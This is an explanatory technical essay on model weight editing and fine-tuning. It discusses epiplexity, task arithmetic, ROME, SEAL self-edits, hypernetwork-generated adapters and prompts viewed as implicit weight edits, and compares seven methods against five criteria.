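Measured by the length of their shortest description, as in standard information theory, AlphaZero's weights contain almost no information. The rules of chess and the training program are both short, and a deterministic calculation can't make the shortest description of its result much longer than the descriptions of its input and program combined. But anyone who has only the rules would need an enormous amount of computation to play as well as AlphaZero. Finzi and colleagues resolve this puzzle by measuring information relative to an observer with limited computation.

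For some data X and a time limit T, they consider all programs P that can model the data within the limit, and choose the one with the smallest total of:

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode X using P

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the observer. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity because no program helps predict them. A simple repeating pattern also has very little, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly.

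Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps of three cellular automata. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving on rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and apparent randomness. Only rule 54 had high epiplexity, even though all three rules are equally short. Running a simple program can therefore create information worth learning for an observer with limited computation, but it can also produce only noise.

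A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network and add up how far its loss on each new batch exceeds its final loss. If the losses on four batches are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the estimate is 3 + 1 = 4 bits. Finzi and colleagues used a more rigorous method, which typically takes two to ten times as long, and found more epiplexity in web text than in chess games or small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. An editor may therefore need much less information than a dataset contains.

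An editor may also be able to use stored knowledge in place of computation. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little computation seemed to learn increasingly complicated shortcuts for predicting the result. With enough computation, a model that wrote out the intermediate steps did better, and its estimated program was much shorter. Finzi and colleagues think it had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The models with less computation needed more stored structure to compensate.

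We can't work out from epiplexity how much computation an editor needs. Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with trained neural networks. Their figures measure how much structure training extracted, and another method might extract the same structure with less computation. They also prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, but this lower bound is far below the amount of structure trained models appear to contain.

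### What a knowledgeable editor still needs

An editor that starts with enough information can use just a few bits of feedback to find better weights. When RandOpt picks the best of 5,000 random changes, the choice provides at most log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3, bits of information. That is far too little to teach a network mathematics, so nearly all of the chosen network's mathematical ability must come from pretraining.

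In principle, an editor that already has the relevant knowledge may need no feedback, but testing is often the easiest way to find mistakes. Someone who understood Granite completely could have predicted from its weights that it would misread the arithmetic circuit's answers, but a short test was much easier.

The feedback claim still holds for anything the editor's knowledge doesn't determine, such as which of two answers people will prefer. It also holds when the editor's knowledge is wrong. If the editor's records contain the company's old address, the editor can write that address into the weights perfectly, and no calculation from those records will reveal the mistake.

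## When a weight edit counts as fine-tuning in disguise

People who agree on how a method works can still disagree about what to call it. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as an alternative to fine-tuning, while Gupta and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning in two steps. Some definitions are so broad that they leave nothing to argue about. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) counts any change to a model after pretraining as editing, which makes fine-tuning a kind of editing, but one could just as easily define every edit as a kind of fine-tuning.

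### Any edit can be written as a training step

Take any target weights θ*, however someone found them, and define this loss:

L(θ) = ½‖θ − θ*‖²

Its gradient is θ − θ*, so a training step with a learning rate of 1 gives:

θ − (θ − θ*) = θ*

If the one-weight network from the first section has θ = 1 and the target is 3, the gradient is −2 and one step lands on 3. One step can also reach a target of −50, although that makes the network useless. Any edit, even a typing error, therefore gives the same weights as one step of gradient descent on some loss.

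This is true but uninformative, because nobody can write down the loss without already having θ*. Other losses can also be built from a known weight change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe a language model's reading of a prompt as a series of gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any series of weight changes fits this description. For a change G to a matrix W and a learning rate h, the loss −trace(GᵀW)/h has the gradient −G/h at every W, so one gradient step adds exactly G.

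Allowing only losses that measure performance on real data doesn't help either. The one-weight network ends at θ = 3 whether someone divides 6 by 2 or runs gradient descent, so we have to look at how the editor found the weights to tell editing from fine-tuning.

### Five criteria

An edit seems more like fine-tuning if:

1. the editor computes gradients of a loss on the task
2. the editor repeatedly tries a change and corrects it
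3. the editor needs data from the task when making the edit
4. the edit takes as much computation as fine-tuning to the same gain
5. the editor can't say beforehand what each change will do

Each of these works well in some cases and badly in others.

Sah wrote the arithmetic circuit into Granite without computing any gradients, and it would be odd to call that fine-tuning. But MeZO only estimates gradients, and its inventors reasonably call it fine-tuning. If we defined fine-tuning as any edit that uses exact or estimated gradients, we would have to decide how rough an estimate can be.

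Gradient descent differs from the least-squares formula in using trial and correction, even when both reach the same weights. However, a run that stops after one step is still fine-tuning, although it hasn't corrected anything yet.

Checking whether a weight edit needs task data is a good way to distinguish fine-tuning from compiling a program into weights. This test works badly for new facts, such as a company's new address, because any editing method must be given those facts.

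The amount of computation is a useful criterion for anyone who wants to use less of it, and by that criterion RandOpt is fairly judged no better than fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on a small, well-chosen part of the data can also save a lot of computation, and it would be strange not to call that fine-tuning.

The designer of a hand-coded adder can explain what each weight is for before running the network. A developer who fine-tunes 7 billion weights can't, but can still easily predict how a small training step on any one of them will change the loss. By the first-order estimate in the fifth section, a step that changes one weight by −ηg lowers the loss by about ηg². In the one-weight network at θ = 1, the gradient is −16, so a step with a learning rate of 0.001 should lower the loss by 0.256, and it actually lowers it by 0.255.

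### Task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

Ilharco and colleagues add these vectors to a model, subtract them from it or combine several:

θ_new = θ + λτ

They choose the number λ, which sets the size of the change, by testing on held-out examples.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" used fine-tuning on toxic comments to find a weight edit that makes GPT-2 Large less toxic. The fine-tuning raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 percent. Subtracting the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model lowered the share to 0.8 percent. The model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts text less well, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments worked less well, with 1.8 percent toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2.

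They also used subtraction to make CLIP, a model that matches images with text, forget eight image-classification tasks. ImageNet served as a check on what else changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest CLIP model they tested:

| Change to the model | Tasks to forget | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
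| Fine-tuning towards a higher loss | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector had the same magnitude as the task vector in each layer and lowered the ImageNet score by the same amount. Fine-tuning towards a higher loss made the model forget more, but it also ruined the model's performance on everything else.

Adding task vectors to a model's weights combines skills in one model. With two task vectors added, CLIP reached on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and with all eight it reached 91.2 percent.

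Vectors can even help with a task for which there are no labelled examples. Suppose we want a model to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, but only Amazon reviews have labels. We can fine-tune on the labelled Amazon reviews, and also fine-tune one model on plain Yelp text and another on plain Amazon text. Then we combine the vectors:

τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

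With the language model T5-small, the arithmetic gave 89.9 percent accuracy on Yelp. The model fine-tuned only on Amazon sentiment scored 88.6, and one fine-tuned on labelled Yelp reviews scored 91.1, so the arithmetic closed about half of the gap. With the larger T5-large, the arithmetic added only 0.1 points.

### How close task vectors are to gradients

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove that adding task vectors can be exactly the same as training on all the tasks together. The simplest case has one weight and two tasks, with losses ½(θ − 2)² and ½(θ − 4)². Starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, separate training and joint training compare like this:

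| Steps | Task vector for the first task | Task vector for the second task | Sum | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| Very many | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

After one step, each task vector is the negative gradient times the learning rate, so their sum equals one step of joint training. In later steps, joint training uses the gradients of both tasks at the new weights, while each separate run uses only its own task's gradient. The sum therefore overshoots, and in this example λ = ½ corrects the final result. By the theorem, beyond the first step and for small learning rates, the gap between the sum and joint training depends on the square of the learning rate and on the curvature of the losses.

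The exact result is less surprising than it sounds, because it covers only a single step on the full dataset, and a training step is by definition the negative gradient times the learning rate. The theorem doesn't cover normal fine-tuning, which takes many steps on small batches, often with Adam. *Model Merging* (2026) restates the theorem under the same assumptions.

The experiments are better evidence about practice. On seven image benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found that merging models after one pass through the data worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. Gradients from the first five passes had cosine similarities above 0.8 with those from the first pass, so early training largely set the direction. But task vectors aren't just gradients. When *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced CLIP models with linear approximations, adding task vectors gave clearly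 lower accuracy.

Adding λτ to a network of 7 billion weights takes 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, only as much as running the network on one token. Choosing λ takes far more. Testing 20 values on a million tokens each uses two-thirds as much computation as the fine-tuning run in the first section.

Whether task vectors save computation depends on how often people reuse them. Eight fine-tuning runs process about as much data as one joint run on all eight tasks, so making a single combined model from task vectors saves no computation. But Ilharco and colleagues tested every combination of their eight vectors. If the tasks are equally large, training a joint model for each combination would take as much computation as 1,024 single-task runs, while making the vectors took only eight. Editing weights with task vectors therefore counts as fine-tuning if the edit includes making the vectors, but not if someone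 downloads them and adds them.

### Edits that are instructions for training

An "edit" can also be text rather than a change to the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a language model produces "self-edits", text it writes for its own fine-tuning, sometimes with settings such as the learning rate. Gradient descent then changes the weights.

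In their main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B reads a passage and writes down what follows from it. A copy of the model trains a LoRA adapter on this text and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Zweiger and colleagues sample five self-edits for each of 50 passages, keep the one that helps most with each passage, and fine-tune the model to write more like it. After two rounds, these were the percentages of correct answers:

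| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and Qwen's text before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's text | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and Qwen's text after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model learned to write better training material for itself than a much larger model wrote for it. All the information still came from the passage, but gradient descent stored more of it when the training material spelled out the passage's implications.

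In a second experiment, Llama 3.2 1B selected the learning rate, the number of training passes, and, from a list, ways to vary the examples of a visual puzzle. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent before SEAL training. The best settings chosen by people reached 100 percent. Zweiger and colleagues used only eight puzzles in this test, selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

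Testing one SEAL self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it involves fine-tuning and evaluating a model. At that rate, testing the 500 self-edits from two rounds one after another would take about four to six hours. SEAL also doesn't protect earlier knowledge, and the model's answers about earlier passages gradually got worse as it learned new ones.

Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave the model more freedom in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*. Qwen3 8B had to write its own instructions for generating the training text, instead of following a template written by people, and it also chose important training settings. Its best result was 45.1 percent, while the best human template, which asks for several rewrites of the passage, reached 50.3 percent. The model's proposals also quickly became similar to one another. Even in this version, ordinary next-token training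 turned the text into weight changes.

SEAL is therefore openly a form of fine-tuning. The model chooses the data and settings, which can make fine-tuning more effective, but every change to the weights still relies on an external optimizer. *Towards Self-Editing Models*, a post on the website of SEAL co-creator Jyothish Pari, describes the more ambitious goal of models that change their own weights and structure without relying solely on such an optimizer.

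### Generated adapters look different

If hypernetworks imitated fine-tuning, we might expect their adapters to resemble fine-tuned ones. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE with two kinds of fine-tuned adapters for the same passages, one trained on the text of the passage and the other on questions and answers about it.

For each method, they measured the cosine similarity between adapters for different passages and the average size of the weight change:

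| Model | Method | Average cosine | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 0.144 | 30.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuning on text | 0.005 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuning on questions | 0.014 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | SHINE | 0.888 | 209.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning on text | 0.001 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning on questions | 0.025 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuned adapters for different passages were almost unrelated, while SHINE's adapters nearly all pointed the same way. One direction accounted for 88.8 percent of their combined squared size. This shared part may prepare the model to use information from an adapter, but it can't identify a particular passage. The part that differs between passages is still large. If each SHINE adapter is one shared change plus an unrelated individual one, the individual part has a size of about 70, at least eight times that of a whole fine-tuned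 adapter.

These differences affect how the adapters combine. Adding ten unrelated vectors of equal length gives a sum about 3.2 times as long as each one, but with SHINE's average cosine the sum is about 9.5 times as long. When Yang and colleagues added ten SHINE adapters together, the F1 score on SQuAD questions fell from 56.8 with the right single adapter to 0. With Doc-to-LoRA it fell from 66.8 to 0.6. Merging the generator's internal representations before it produced the weights worked better, with scores of 30.2 for SHINE and 21.0 for Doc-to-LoRA, but these are still far below the single-adapter scores.

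The measurements show that these two generators don't reproduce the weight changes that the two kinds of fine-tuning make, but the generated changes could still work by the same mechanism, because different weights can do the same thing. In the two-by-two example in the fourth section, the two versions of ROME's formula gave edits with a cosine similarity of only 0.71, yet both sent the key (1, 0) to the target (0, 1).

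The comparison also doesn't include fine-tuning by context distillation, which is how Doc-to-LoRA learned, so some of the difference may come from the training goal rather than from using a generator. Fine-tuned adapters can also look unrelated because LoRA training usually starts with one of the two thin matrices random, so even two runs on the same passage can produce very different changes. And by the one-step argument, every generated adapter, however unusual, is still the result of fine-tuning on some loss.

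### When a prompt acts like a weight edit

Reading a prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, but Dherin and colleagues prove that its effect can be the same as that of a temporary weight edit. Let a be the vector that an attention layer passes to the next feedforward layer without the prompt, a′ the same vector with the prompt, and W the first matrix of the feedforward layer. We want an edit that makes the layer treat a as the original matrix treats a′:

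(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

The smallest edit that does this is:

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

If W is the identity matrix, a is (1, 0) and a′ is (1, 1), then:

ΔW = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), as if the prompt were there.

This is ROME's formula with C as the identity, a as the key and Wa′ as the target. ROME has to find its target by gradient descent, but here the target comes from running the model with the prompt. The edit therefore saves no computation, and the model never computes the edit itself.

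The proof works for any prompt and any weights, even random ones, as long as the vector a isn't zero. Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output, so an exact match requires changing a bias as well as W, and every layer needs its own changes. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the original analysis concerned the last token without saying so, and also examines other positions.

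The most important condition is that the edit depends on the token the model is processing. Suppose that for another token, the prompt changes the vector from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The edited matrix above still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), so this token needs a different edit. A prompt therefore acts like a separate weight edit for each token, and no single edit is guaranteed to replace it.

A fixed edit can come close in simple cases. Dherin and colleagues calculated the exact edits for up to 100 inputs and used least squares to find the single edit that best fitted them all. Using more inputs also made this edit work better on new ones. But all their experiments used linear regression rather than language, and this one used a one-layer transformer. Doc-to-LoRA attempts something similar for whole documents, and the dependence on the token may be one reason why a model recalls less with its adapters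 than with the document in the prompt.

Dherin and colleagues show that, for a simplified kind of attention with suitably chosen weights, reading a list of examples in a prompt has exactly the same effect as one step of gradient descent on the squared error. In their experiments with ordinary attention, the weight edits implied by the prompt and those made by real fine-tuning pointed in similar directions and lowered the loss in similar ways. In general, though, the implied edits can be described as gradient descent only because any series of changes can be.

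Researchers also disagree about how much models learn from prompts. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which giving the examples random labels hardly reduced performance, which suggests that the examples mostly helped the model identify a task it had already learned. They also cite later work in which larger models learned from deliberately switched labels.

### The criteria applied

The table below applies the five criteria to seven methods. It covers only the edit itself, not the preparation. "Yes" means the method resembles fine-tuning.

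| Method | Task gradients? | Trial and correction? | Task data? | As much computation? | Hard to predict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Yes, to find the target | Yes, up to 20 steps | Yes, one statement | Yes | Partly |
| MEND | Yes, one | No | Yes, one statement | No | Yes |
| RandOpt | No | Trial only | Yes, 200 questions | Yes | Yes |
| Hand-coded addition | No | Only to fix mistakes | No | Depends on who writes it | No |
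| Doc-to-LoRA | No | No | Yes, one document | No | Yes |
| Adding task vectors | No | Only to choose λ | Yes, to choose λ | No | Partly |
| SEAL | Yes | Yes | Yes, one passage | Yes | Yes |

Only SEAL resembles fine-tuning in every column, and hand-coded addition resembles it least. The other methods resemble it in some columns but not others, so calling them "editing" or "fine-tuning" is more misleading than informative.

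Counting preparation would change the answers for MEND, Doc-to-LoRA and task vectors, which all depend on earlier gradient training.

### Which criteria matter

For someone who wants to save computation, only the fourth criterion matters, with preparation included and spread over all uses. A method that uses gradients can still save computation. Using a formula doesn't guarantee savings, since the neural tangent kernel formula in the third section would take thousands of times as much computation as fine-tuning on the same tokens.

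The fifth criterion matters most to someone who needs to know what an edit will do before using it, but whether an edit meets the criterion depends on what they want to predict. The slope predicts how a small step will change the average loss, but not which answers will change. ROME's formula guarantees what one matrix will output for one key, but MEMIT, which uses a similar formula, often changed the answers to other questions about the same subject. The designer of an adder can predict its answer to every problem because they chose the algorithm.

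None of the five criteria measures how well a method controls what else changes. Subtracting a task vector and fine-tuning towards a higher loss both rely on gradients from the tasks to forget, yet subtraction left CLIP with 72.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet and fine-tuning left it with 16.3 percent. Control depends on whether the method holds anything fixed. The prompt formula leaves the matrix's output unchanged for every input perpendicular to a, and ROME uses C to limit changes on ordinary text. Fine-tuning can offer similar protection by including old examples in the training data or limiting how far the weights move.

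Such protection covers only what the editor thought to protect. For example, Sah found that one version of the arithmetic circuit made Granite worse at school maths. An editor who cares about side effects therefore has to test for them, whether or not the edit counts as fine-tuning.
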